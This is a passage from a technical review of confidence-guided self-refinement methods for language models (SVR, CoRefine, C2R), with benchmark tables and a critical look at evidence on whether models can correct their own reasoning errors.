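and this is highest at $c = 2.1p - 0.8$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the Brier part alone, the best confidence would be $p$ itself. With the full reward, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right should get 0.46, and one with a 90% chance should get 1. The reward pushes confidence down when $p$ is below about 73% and up when it is above.

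This is reasonable for a stopping rule, because it spreads the scores on either side of the threshold. It also affects the verdict. A model that maximised this term would write Correct only when the answer had at least a 78% chance of being right. Its best confidence would be 0.83 at that point and would reach the threshold of 0.85 at a 79% chance, so the verdict and the threshold would stop the loop at almost the same answers. Such a model would never write Unsure, because Incorrect earns more at any given confidence unless the answer is certain to be right. The real model is some way from this ideal, with 29.9% of questions, averaged over the benchmarks, ending in a premature stop.

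### SVR's scores

Chen and colleagues trained one model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. They trained a second on GSM8K and a third on competition mathematics, and they used the third for the other five tests. The scores below are the shares of problems solved, first by the original Qwen3.5-2B in one attempt and then by SVR.

| Benchmark | Problems | Original model | SVR | Average cycles |
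|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1,000 | 0.529 | 0.839 | 2.69 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 1.12 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.564 | 0.676 | 2.33 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 0.316 | 0.417 | 3.74 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.364 | 0.449 | 1.56 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.325 | 0.550 | 3.08 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 6.40 |
| Average | | 0.420 | 0.563 | 2.99 |

The average counts every benchmark equally, so the 30 problems of AIME26 weigh as much as the 1,319 of GSM8K. Counting every problem equally instead hardly changes the result. Accuracy then rises from about 56% to 70%, a gain of 13.6 points rather than 14.3. Countdown raises the benchmark average, but the other six benchmarks still gain 11.6 points on average.

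The number of cycles generally rises with difficulty, from 1.12 on grade-school problems to 6.40 on AIME26. MinervaMath is an exception, where the loop usually stopped after one or two cycles even though more than half of the answers it returned were wrong.

When Chen and colleagues turned off the stopping rule and ran the same trained models for a fixed number of cycles, the average score never rose above 0.450. They also trained a comparison system whose prompts revealed after each cycle whether the previous answer was right. It ran for ten cycles, returned the last answer, and averaged 0.519. SVR scored 4.4 points higher without that information. This gap doesn't measure the value of stopping alone, because the two systems also differ in their training and prompts. But it suggests that continuing after a right answer can lower the score substantially, even when the prompt confirms that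 the answer is right.

The figure of 0.563 is probably slightly inflated. It comes from the best of three training runs, and the other two scored 0.551 and 0.555. It also uses a threshold of 0.85, the best of the ten that Chen and colleagues tried on these benchmarks. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 gave averages of 0.539 and 0.519. Some of this peak looks like chance. The model always picked its most likely token, so raising the threshold should never shorten a run. Yet the average number of cycles fell from 2.99 at a threshold of 0.50 to 2.85 at 0.65, so the runs must have differed in some other way. But even the worst of the ten thresholds gave an average almost 10 points above the original model's.

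### CoRefine: a controller for an unchanged model

SVR requires reinforcement learning on all of the language model's parameters. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, February 2026) introduces CoRefine, which leaves the language model unchanged. It instead trains a small separate network, the controller, to use the model's token probabilities after each cycle to select the next step.

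Their measure of confidence at token position $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(20)$ are the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens. The minus sign makes this look like a measure of doubt, but it works the other way. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities with very large negative logarithms, and $C_i$ is high. If all 20 tokens had a probability of 5%, it would be only 3. Typical averages for the models they tested were between 15 and 18. The number has no direct reading as a chance of being right, so a user cannot pick a sensible threshold just by looking at it.

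How confidence changes over the whole output is also more informative than its level at any one point. In outputs from an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrong answers started with slightly higher confidence than right ones (16.66 against 16.61) and ended with lower confidence (15.51 against 17.00). With Qwen3-32B, confidence fell in both right and wrong outputs, but more steeply in the wrong ones. Because the pattern differs between models, Jin and colleagues train a separate controller for each one.

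An output often runs to between 5,000 and 20,000 tokens. CoRefine divides it into 16 equal stretches and averages the confidence within each, so one number covers 625 tokens of a 10,000-token output. Finer divisions gave worse results because the values jump around so much from token to token. The controller, with about 211,000 parameters, slides short filters along the 16 numbers to pick up patterns such as a dip followed by a recovery. It then gives a probability to each of three actions, and CoRefine takes the likeliest:

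- **Halt** returns the current answer.
- **Rethink** has the model check its reasoning again.
- **Alternative** has the model try a different method.

The loop can run for 20 cycles but averages about 2.7. Each decision takes the controller less than a millisecond.

The controller's only input is the 16 numbers from the latest output. It receives none of the text of the question, the reasoning or the answer. Jin and colleagues tried using the text and found that hedging words such as "maybe" were common in both right and wrong outputs. They describe halting as a response to stable confidence and an unchanged answer between cycles, but the version they recommend can't detect whether the answer has changed.

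### CoRefine's prompts

The prompt for both kinds of retry includes the problem and a summary of earlier attempts that keeps each final answer and the main steps but is 90–95% shorter. For a rethink, the prompt also includes roughly the last 800 tokens of the previous reasoning and an instruction to verify each step and confirm the answer if it holds up. CoRefine should preserve a right answer more easily than SVR because it keeps the end of the previous attempt and the answer, whereas SVR keeps the beginning.

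The prompt for an alternative tells the model that its earlier approaches "have not succeeded" and that it should use a completely different method, but nobody has checked whether those approaches failed. If the controller has misjudged a right answer, the prompt gives the model false information and pushes it away from that answer. SVR's wording is more careful because it attributes the doubt to the model's own earlier self-check.

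### How CoRefine's labels are made

The controller learns from past outputs, each labeled with the best action. Jin and colleagues compare answers with the reference answer and label every correct one "halt". They label a wrong answer from a multi-cycle run "rethink" if a later cycle succeeded with the same approach, and "alternative" if a later cycle succeeded with a different one.

Many wrong answers have no such history, either because they come from independent single attempts or because no later cycle succeeded. For these, Jin and colleagues use rules of thumb based on confidence. They assign "rethink" when confidence declines steadily or drops late, and "alternative" when it swings widely.

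This method could be circular, since if the labels come from confidence and the controller predicts them from confidence, it may only learn to imitate the rules. Jin and colleagues respond that 67–72% of the data consists of right answers, whose labels don't depend on confidence. They also say that about 40% of the data comes from multi-cycle runs with real outcomes, which can correct the starting assumption that the rules supply.

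This answer works well for the decision to stop. The "halt" label depends only on whether the answer is right, so circularity can't affect the decision to stop or continue, though it does affect the choice between the two kinds of retry. For that choice, the evidence from multi-cycle runs is also weaker than Jin and colleagues suggest when they call it causal. When a run succeeds after a change of method, we can't tell whether another look at the old method would also have worked.

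A wrong answer never gets the label "halt", even if no later cycle corrects it, so a perfect controller would run any question the model cannot solve to the limit of 20 cycles. Jin and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1 per cycle to the training objective to encourage earlier halting. But in the formula they give, the penalty depends only on an output's position in a recorded run. The controller's choices don't affect this penalty, so it cannot change what the controller learns.

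### Problems in training the controller, and its scores

An early version of the controller reached 88% agreement with the labels because its inputs mistakenly included whether the previous attempt had succeeded, which gave away part of the label. Without those inputs, agreement fell to 83–84%, compared with about 70% for always choosing "halt". The retrained controllers halted after the first cycle on every question.

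This happened because average token confidence fell from 15.65 in the first cycle to 12.94 in the second, and to between 8 and 9 after that. The training data mixed all the cycles, so every first attempt looked unusually confident. Adjusting each score for the typical level in its cycle led the controller to continue on 7–30% of questions, but accuracy didn't improve overall. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend the unadjusted scores. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the average of 2.7 cycles they report for CoRefine, because the unadjusted scores had made the controllers halt at once.

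The reported gains over a single attempt are large. Across four sets of 30 competition problems, the DeepSeek model's average score rose from 74.4% to 86.2%, and Qwen3-32B's from 70.5% to 80.9%. The biggest improvement was on the February 2025 HMMT problems, where the DeepSeek model went from 58.0% to 81.3%. Jin and colleagues trained the controllers on 30% of the problems in these contests and planned to evaluate on the other 70%, but the scores appear to cover all 30 problems in each set. This overlap is less serious than it would be for a language model, because a controller whose only input is 16 numbers can't memorise answers, but it could still make the stopping decisions look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

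### Refinement through sub-questions

*Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents C2R, a method that needs no training. If the least likely token in the first answer falls below a set probability, the model writes and answers five sub-questions, then answers the main question four more times, each time using a different pair of the sub-questions. C2R replaces the first answer with the most confident new one only if the new answer's confidence is higher by a set margin, because the sub-questions raised confidence by 0.11 on average without making the answers more accurate.

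### Where each design puts the stopping decision

| Design | What developers train | Confidence while in use | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TAP | The language model | No separate score | The model ends its own output |
| SVR | The language model | A number the model writes | A fixed rule on verdict and confidence |
| CoRefine | The controller only | Token probabilities across the output | The controller chooses to halt |
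| C2R | Nothing | The lowest token probability in the answer | Fixed thresholds |

Lee and colleagues built the decision about when to stop into the language model, so anyone who wanted an R-TAP model to stop later would have to retrain it.

In SVR, the model supplies a verdict on its answer and a confidence, and a rule outside the model decides whether to stop by comparing them with a threshold that the user can change at any time. But the same parameters produce both the answer and the verdict, so a misunderstanding that leads to a wrong answer can also lead the model to judge that answer "Correct" with high confidence.

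CoRefine uses a separate network to decide when to stop, so developers can retrain or replace that network without changing the language model. However, they need access to the model's token probabilities, and the network can't detect errors that the model makes with complete confidence. C2R can't detect these errors either, but it is the only one of the four methods that compares the new answer with the old one before replacing it. When SVR or CoRefine makes the model retry a question it had answered correctly, the correct answer is lost unless the model produces it again.

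## The case that repeated reasoning seldom corrects errors

All four designs assume that another cycle of reasoning corrects a useful share of wrong answers. A stopping rule only chooses which answers to send back, so if further reasoning mostly returns the same answer, even a perfect rule gains very little. Sceptics claim that a model rarely changes an answer once it has reached one. They also claim that there is no reason to expect a better answer when a model rereads its own work, because it receives no new information. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might change its answers constantly without improving them, or keep wrong answers that a careful second reading would have corrected.

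### Two results from 2023

Huang and colleagues used three prompts in a row to have the model answer a question, review its answer and report problems, and then answer again in light of the review. They ran up to two rounds of this on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In a second version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched.

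| Model and test | First answer (%) | After two rounds, without labels (%) | With labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Accuracy in the last column can't fall, because correct answers are never sent back to the model for revision. Part of the gain also takes no skill, since a model told that its choice was wrong can try another option.

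They argue that the losses occur because the first answer is already close to the best the model can give to the original prompt, and asking it to find problems adds an instruction that can lead it away from that answer. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look relevant, so the model has plausible alternatives to switch to.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in how others had measured improvement. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear. Revision raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, first drafts included 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

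The other early result is more hopeful. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first logical error in each solution, except in one task, where a program did. Five language models then tried to find that error. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, although human annotators agreed almost perfectly about the mistakes.

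To test correction, the researchers gave PaLM 2 its own solution up to the step before the first error, had it rewrite the faulty step until the result was different, and let it continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step. PaLM 2 never reread its mistake, which had been removed from the text, so "correction" here means a new attempt that starts from the steps before the error.

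All these models date from 2023, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but both experimental designs are still sound.

### What think-then-answer models do after a first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on newer models. The researchers studied eight think-then-answer models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems, and collected 3,427 responses from each model. Such models often reach an answer partway through their reasoning and then keep going. The researchers had another language model read each response line by line and mark every candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marked candidates in a sample of 100 responses. The paper calls the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

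Over 90% of reflections kept the answer they started with, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidate answers.

The models also checked more on easier problems. Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per response on the fairly easy MATH500 but only 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024. This is evidence that the models are poor at determining when to stop, but a confidence-guided stopping rule is meant to fix that problem.

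### Training on more reflection

Models trained on long, reflective solutions do much better, which is odd if reflections rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on solutions written by a stronger model. They made six training sets by cutting the same solutions off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

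With solutions by Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for 0.3. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, with 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from reflections. The usual summary of this work leaves out the DeepSeek-R1 result, in which reflections contributed a larger share of the gain.

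An obvious objection is that a model can't learn to correct errors from examples that contain none. The training solutions had to be correct wherever they were cut, so nearly all the extra reflections must have confirmed an answer that was already right.

A second experiment addresses this objection. For about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one solution that included a repair and another that only confirmed a right answer. They used these to build five training sets, in which the share of solutions with a repair ranged from 0% to 100%. Changing the share made no visible difference. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend in either.

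A repair rate of 5% would make a loop much less useful. In the earlier worked example, the rule added 4.8 points with a repair rate of 20%, but it would add only 1.2 points at 5%, before subtracting any losses from damage.

### Does rereading supply information?

The claim about principle has a simple mathematical core. Let $K$ be the question together with everything stored in the model's parameters, $A$ the model's first attempt, and $Y$ the right answer. The model produces $A$ from $K$ and random draws, and from nothing else. Once $K$ is given, $A$ therefore carries no information about $Y$:

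$$I(Y; A \mid K) = 0$$

This is correct, but if it ruled out a benefit from another cycle, it would also rule out a benefit from the reasoning a model writes before its first answer. That reasoning also comes from $K$ and random draws and adds no information in this sense, yet it makes answers far more accurate. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and written steps let it build on intermediate results. Another cycle could help in the same way, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

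Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran the most direct ones. Five language models answered each question, then saw their own answer and could keep or change it. One task was to rate 908 film reviews from 1 to 10. Another, MalAlgoQA, gave a maths question and an answer to it, and asked which of four explanations best matched that answer. They measured the gain from revision in bits:

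$$\Delta I = \log_2 \hat p_2 - \log_2 \hat p_1$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the shares of ten runs that gave the right answer before and after revision. Going from five right runs to six is a gain of 0.26 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is accuracy on a different scale, so "no information gained" means only that accuracy didn't rise. On MalAlgoQA, the gain was close to zero for every model. For the film ratings, they used an equivalent formula based on squared error, and the gain was clearly negative.

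Their control condition, in which the model answered the question a second time without seeing its first answer, is more useful than their formula. For four of the five models, accuracy on MalAlgoQA differed by no more than half a point with and without the first answer in view. For the fifth, Claude 3.5, seeing the first answer lowered accuracy by 2 points. If models were really checking for errors when they reread their answers, we would expect them to do better than when they start over.

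In one exception, Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% on a set of questions about the order of events with its earlier answer in view and 53.0% without it, a statistically significant gain. Tao and colleagues write that no such case occurred, which contradicts their own table.

The pattern held with more passes and with newer models. In runs of up to five passes, any gain came in the first revision. After one revision, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

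Two features of the prompt weaken the conclusion. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and included a statement that agreement was not required, which invites disagreement. It also called for only a sentence or two of explanation, which leaves little visible room for checking. When Tao and colleagues reran the film ratings with a prompt to revise only on finding a specific error, the losses shrank but didn't disappear.

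The second problem is that a lack of outside information can't by itself explain why the models failed. Crowdworkers improved when they did the same tasks under the same rules, with their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rising from 83% to 88%. Some of them may have been revising other people's answers, which does bring in new information, but those who revised their own had no outside information either.

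### Knowing that an answer is wrong, and knowing where

Tao and colleagues also looked for where revision fails. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so the problem was not simply a failure to notice errors. The models replaced too few wrong answers with right ones to improve overall.

In one experiment, researchers told each model whether its answer was correct. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, but Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17% of its wrong ones, GPT-4o only 33% and DeepSeek-R1 only 41%. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would correct 33% on average.

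This looks like the reverse of what Tyen and colleagues found, but the models were given different help. Their model, PaLM 2, could fix errors well enough when it restarted just before its first mistake, whereas these models were told only that a mistake existed.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory of why locating the first error matters. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes is correct. Learning that one route failed leaves 1,023, while learning that its third step was the first wrong one settles the first three steps and leaves 128. A model that can locate its own first error can therefore greatly narrow the search without outside help or knowledge of the solution. The analysis also covers a model that sometimes flags a correct step or notices an error a few steps late.

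So the principle fails in general. It can hold only when the model is better at locating errors than at avoiding them. This condition is demanding, and whether a model meets it depends on the task.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks with this in mind. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false" and must set every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses one by one.

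| Model | First answer (%) | After one revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 |

On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model turned more than 2.1% of all formulas from right to wrong. Re-generation can't easily explain this, because replacing each answer with a second attempt that is no better would leave average accuracy unchanged. Either the second attempts were better or the models could identify which answers to keep. Unlike the first prompt, the review prompt spelled out how to check each clause, so some of the gain may be of the kind that Huang and colleagues warned about.

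Results were more mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues divided it into 23 parts and had two language models rate how easy each part's answers are to check. Revision tended to help more on parts whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on parts that required more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell 4.3 on film recommendations. On the open-answer questions, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only 1.4 points, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained 11.7.

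These gains probably overstate how much the critique helps. For the open-answer questions, the model was first prompted to act as a "precise short-answer engine", so the critique may have been its first real chance to reason. There was also no comparison with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task: writing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Items had to be original, clear and not too mathematical. Only 23% of the first items were valid. The models then learned which items had failed, wrote advice to themselves, and tried again, which raised the share to 44%.

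The share of valid items could only rise, because valid items were never sent back, so a rise alone doesn't show that retrying worked well. The increase implies that a retry produced a valid item about 27% of the time, hardly better than the 23% for a first attempt. Retrying without advice also did about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of written advice.

When a retry failed, it repeated the same type of fault 85.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few faults were so common that chance alone would give 74.7%. Still, in one striking case, OpenAI's o4-mini picked a well-known riddle from the test, reasoned that it was not part of the test, and then picked it again on the retry.

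### How earlier reasoning holds a model back

A model can do worse when it rereads its failed answer than when it starts over. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models that saw their own failed program often wrote a nearly identical one. Having the model explain the failure first reduced the copying, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 6.1 points lower with this method than when it started over without seeing its failed program.

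In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of anchoring by intervening in models' reasoning on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E give "M-A-in-E", or Maine. Across eleven recent models, between 3.1% and 22.8% of wrong initial answers ended up right.

For the intervention, the experimenters took two Qwen models at points where the model had detected a conflict in its reasoning and its leading answer was wrong. In one condition, the model continued as usual. In the other, they removed its earlier reasoning and left only the picture, the task and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

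| Model | Cases | Kept the wrong answer: with history | Without history | Repaired it: with history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 60 | 56.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 44 | 47.7% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

Removing the history made the models much more likely to give up a wrong answer, so the earlier reasoning had been keeping them from changing it. But they mostly switched to another wrong answer. Removing the history corrected five more cases for one model and two for the other. It also led to more errors where the leading answer had been right. The team calls these experiments exploratory, and the samples are small.

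Giving the models a description of what the image contained helped more. On 100 puzzles, it raised accuracy by 14 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 10 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. A model that has misread a picture can't correct the mistake by reasoning again from the same misreading, so the sceptics are right here that it needs outside information.

If anchoring is general, it should affect R-TAP most, because each new cycle is generated with every earlier one in context. SVR cuts off most of the previous attempt, which would then seem less like a defect.

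### Corrections that the counts leave out

One objection to Kang and colleagues is that their method misses errors the model corrects before its first candidate answer. If a model makes a slip, writes "wait" and fixes it before reaching any answer, the method treats that text as part of the first try. On hard problems, most of the reasoning comes before the first answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,700 after it.

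*FoE* (2026) supports this reply. It compared the solutions within a single response and found that self-checking was concentrated in the first. In one Qwen model, checks were 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first, and they were shallower and more often left unfinished.

The reply supports the view that models can correct themselves, but it gives little support for a loop that has them reason again. Such a loop starts only after the model has produced an answer, and this evidence suggests that the model does its best checking before then.

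### How a low share can hide many repairs

A stronger reply is that the figure of 2% has the wrong denominator. When most first answers are right, most reflections have nothing to repair, and confirming a right answer is what they should do. What matters to a loop is the share of wrong answers that end up right. The accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B give a net version of this, after subtracting any damage:

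| Problems | First candidate (%) | Final answer (%) | Net share of errors removed | Candidates per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67% | 6.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28% | 6.1 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14% | 5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9% | 3.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2% | 4.3 |

On MATH500, the model removed two thirds of its errors, making a net 26 repairs in roughly 3,000 reflections, or just under 1%. So a repair share below 2% is compatible with very effective correction.

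It can also occur with almost no correction, as in the AIME rows. The errors that remain on hard problems seem to be ones the model can't fix by reasoning again, and a loop would spend most of its cycles on those problems.

Even the rows where reflection helps may overstate its effect. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result or half of a two-part answer for a first candidate, the finished answer would count as a repair. This is less likely on AIME, where each answer is a single whole number. The choice of detector matters. When Kang and colleagues used a smaller one to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points, although later reflection adds only 0.4 points in the table.

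That experiment also gives some support to selective looping. Stopping at the first candidate every time lost 3.8 points on average and used 29.9% fewer tokens. Kang and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether further reflection was likely to help, and let the model continue to a third candidate in those cases. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still used 24.5% fewer tokens. The classifier had no measure of the model's confidence in its answer, and such a measure might have improved its choices.

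### Models that nobody trained to loop

The remaining objection is that these experiments tested the wrong models. Most of the models had not been trained to judge their answers and start again, and no confidence score determined which answers were retried. Poor results from prompting alone don't show what training could achieve.

Kang and colleagues partly answer this, since adding examples of repair to the training data made no difference. But their small models were trained on examples in which both the mistakes and the corrections came from other models, which may not prepare them well to fix their own mistakes. SCoRe, a 2024 method, instead applies reinforcement learning to a model's own first and second attempts.

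Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to teach models to correct their errors by reasoning again. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. A model can earn the usual reward by getting the answer right the first time. R-TAP and SVR add rewards for what happens between reasoning cycles, so their results are a fairer test of whether a model can learn to repair its answers.

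## Does confidence tell right answers from wrong ones?

Every confidence-guided loop depends on wrong answers tending to get lower confidence scores than right ones. A loop can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer that has high confidence or by reconsidering a right answer that has low confidence. These two mistakes have not been equally common in the designs tested so far.

### Confidence over the course of a solution

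Before training CoRefine's controller, Jin and colleagues compared token confidence in right and wrong solutions. They had 12,060 solutions from an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (8,155 right) and 8,354 from Qwen3-32B (6,003 right).

| Model | Part of the solution | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | First 30% | 16.61 | 16.66 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Last 30% | 17.00 | 15.51 |
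| Qwen3-32B | First 30% | 17.86 | 18.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | Last 30% | 17.01 | 15.81 |

In Qwen3-32B, as in the DeepSeek model, wrong solutions start with higher average confidence than right ones and end with lower. That suits a loop, which decides after the answer whether to reason again. But a gap of 1.5 between the averages could occur whether the scores of right and wrong solutions overlap heavily or hardly at all.

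The controller's decisions on validation data are more informative. Jin and colleagues give its precision (the share of "halt" decisions that fell on right answers) and its recall (the share of right answers that it halted on). From these one can work out roughly what it did with each group:

| | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, halted | 1,180 | 1,035 |
| Right answers, sent back | 43 | 184 |
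| Wrong answers, halted | 215 | 63 |
| Wrong answers, sent back | 370 | 356 |
| Share of right answers sent back | 3.5% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers sent back | 63% | 85% |

Joining each pair of shares to the ends of the curve with straight lines, as before, gives an AUROC of about 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.85 for Qwen. In the earlier worked example, where the repair rate is 20%, controllers this good would add 3.6 points for DeepSeek and 4.1 for Qwen. If the repair rate were only 5%, they would add 0.7 and 0.2 points, respectively. So confidence of this quality would be good enough for a useful loop if another cycle can fix a fair share of the errors.

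These figures may overstate how well the controller works. All the solutions came from about 36 problems, and Jin and colleagues describe dividing the solutions, not the problems, into training and validation sets. The same problem therefore probably appears in both sets, and a controller that had learned the typical confidence pattern of an easy problem would do well on the validation set without being able to judge solutions to a new problem.

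The data also mix first attempts with later cycles, in which average confidence is much lower. If later cycles contain more wrong answers, confidence could appear to separate right answers from wrong ones partly because it separates first attempts from later cycles. That would fit the finding that the retrained controllers halted after the first cycle on every question.

### The 92.6% halting precision

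Jin and colleagues highlight a halting precision of 92.6% for CoRefine Tree, a variant tested with the DeepSeek model on all 120 problems from four contests. The variant starts with four independent attempts. Whenever the controller doesn't halt an attempt, that attempt branches into two retries, and the final answer is a vote among the halted attempts. On 94 of the problems, at least half of the controller's decisions were to halt, and 87 of those 94 final answers (92.6%) were right.

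| Contest | Problems with mostly "halt" decisions | Right among these (%) | Single attempt, all 30 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25 | 100.0 | 82.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 24 | 95.8 | 77.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 25 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 20 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| All | 94 | 92.6 | 74.4 |

If the halt decisions had nothing to do with correctness, the precision of a single halted attempt would be about 74%, so a rise of 18 points is evidence that they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some of the rise must come from the vote, which makes answers more accurate whatever the controller does. The HMMT figure is 16 out of 20, and with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

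A more relevant measure for a loop is its accuracy across all early stops, whatever the reason for stopping. CoRefine Tree stopped early on 111 problems and got 93 of them right (83.8%). If the 111 include all 94 problems above, only 6 of the other 17 early stops were right.

The 120 problems include the 30% that supplied the controller's training data, so at least 10 of the 94, and more likely around 28, overlap with that data. This probably matters less than it sounds, because when Jin and colleagues trained a controller on one contest and tested it on the others, it chose the right action about 95% of the time, almost exactly as often as on its own contest. But those test sets seem to have held only about 34 solutions each, and 95% is oddly far above the 84% that the main controllers reached.

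On the validation data, the DeepSeek controller halted on more than a third of the wrong answers, so Jin and colleagues go too far when they claim the controller has a "zero-false-HALT property" and call it a safety guarantee. They base this claim on three printed examples in which the controller never halted on a wrong answer.

### A change of subject

The results so far come from contest mathematics, but Jin and colleagues also ran a test with 205 multiple-choice questions in bioinformatics, adding "insufficient information" as an option. Qwen3-32B's average confidence was 10.3 for right answers, 12.2 when it chose "insufficient information" and 13.8 for wrong answers. On the scale used for mathematics, where higher numbers mean more confidence, the model was on average most confident in its wrong answers.

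Jin and colleagues say that higher scores mean lower confidence here, without explaining why the scale is reversed. Yet they also conclude that the model was more confident when it declined to answer than when it was right, which fits these numbers only if higher scores still mean higher confidence. In that case, a rule carried over from mathematics would have kept the wrong answers and sent the right ones back for more reasoning.

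A new controller trained for this task raised accuracy from 3.4% to 16.3% for Qwen and 23.4% for DeepSeek. Accuracy started so low because the models nearly always chose the extra option, which counted as wrong. Random guessing would score 20% with all five options, and 25% with the four that remained after the retry prompts removed the extra one. These results therefore give little evidence that token confidence separates right from wrong answers outside mathematics.

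### SVR's stopping errors

Chen and colleagues trained SVR's confidence specifically for deciding when to stop, and they report its results on each benchmark. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

| Benchmark | Stopped early (%) | Stopped early and wrong (% of all questions) | Share of early stops that were wrong (%) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 89.7 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.822 | 0.095 |
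| GSM8K | 100.0 | 18.7 | 19 | 0.505 | 0.184 |
| MATH500 | 90.8 | 23.2 | 26 | 0.651 | 0.211 |
| AMC23 | 85.0 | 30.0 | 35 | 0.667 | 0.245 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.1 | 38.4 | 48 | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| AIME26 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 67 | 0.750 | 0.342 |
| MinervaMath | 98.2 | 53.3 | 54 | 0.543 | 0.482 |
| Average | 86.3 | 29.9 | 35 | 0.659 | 0.271 |

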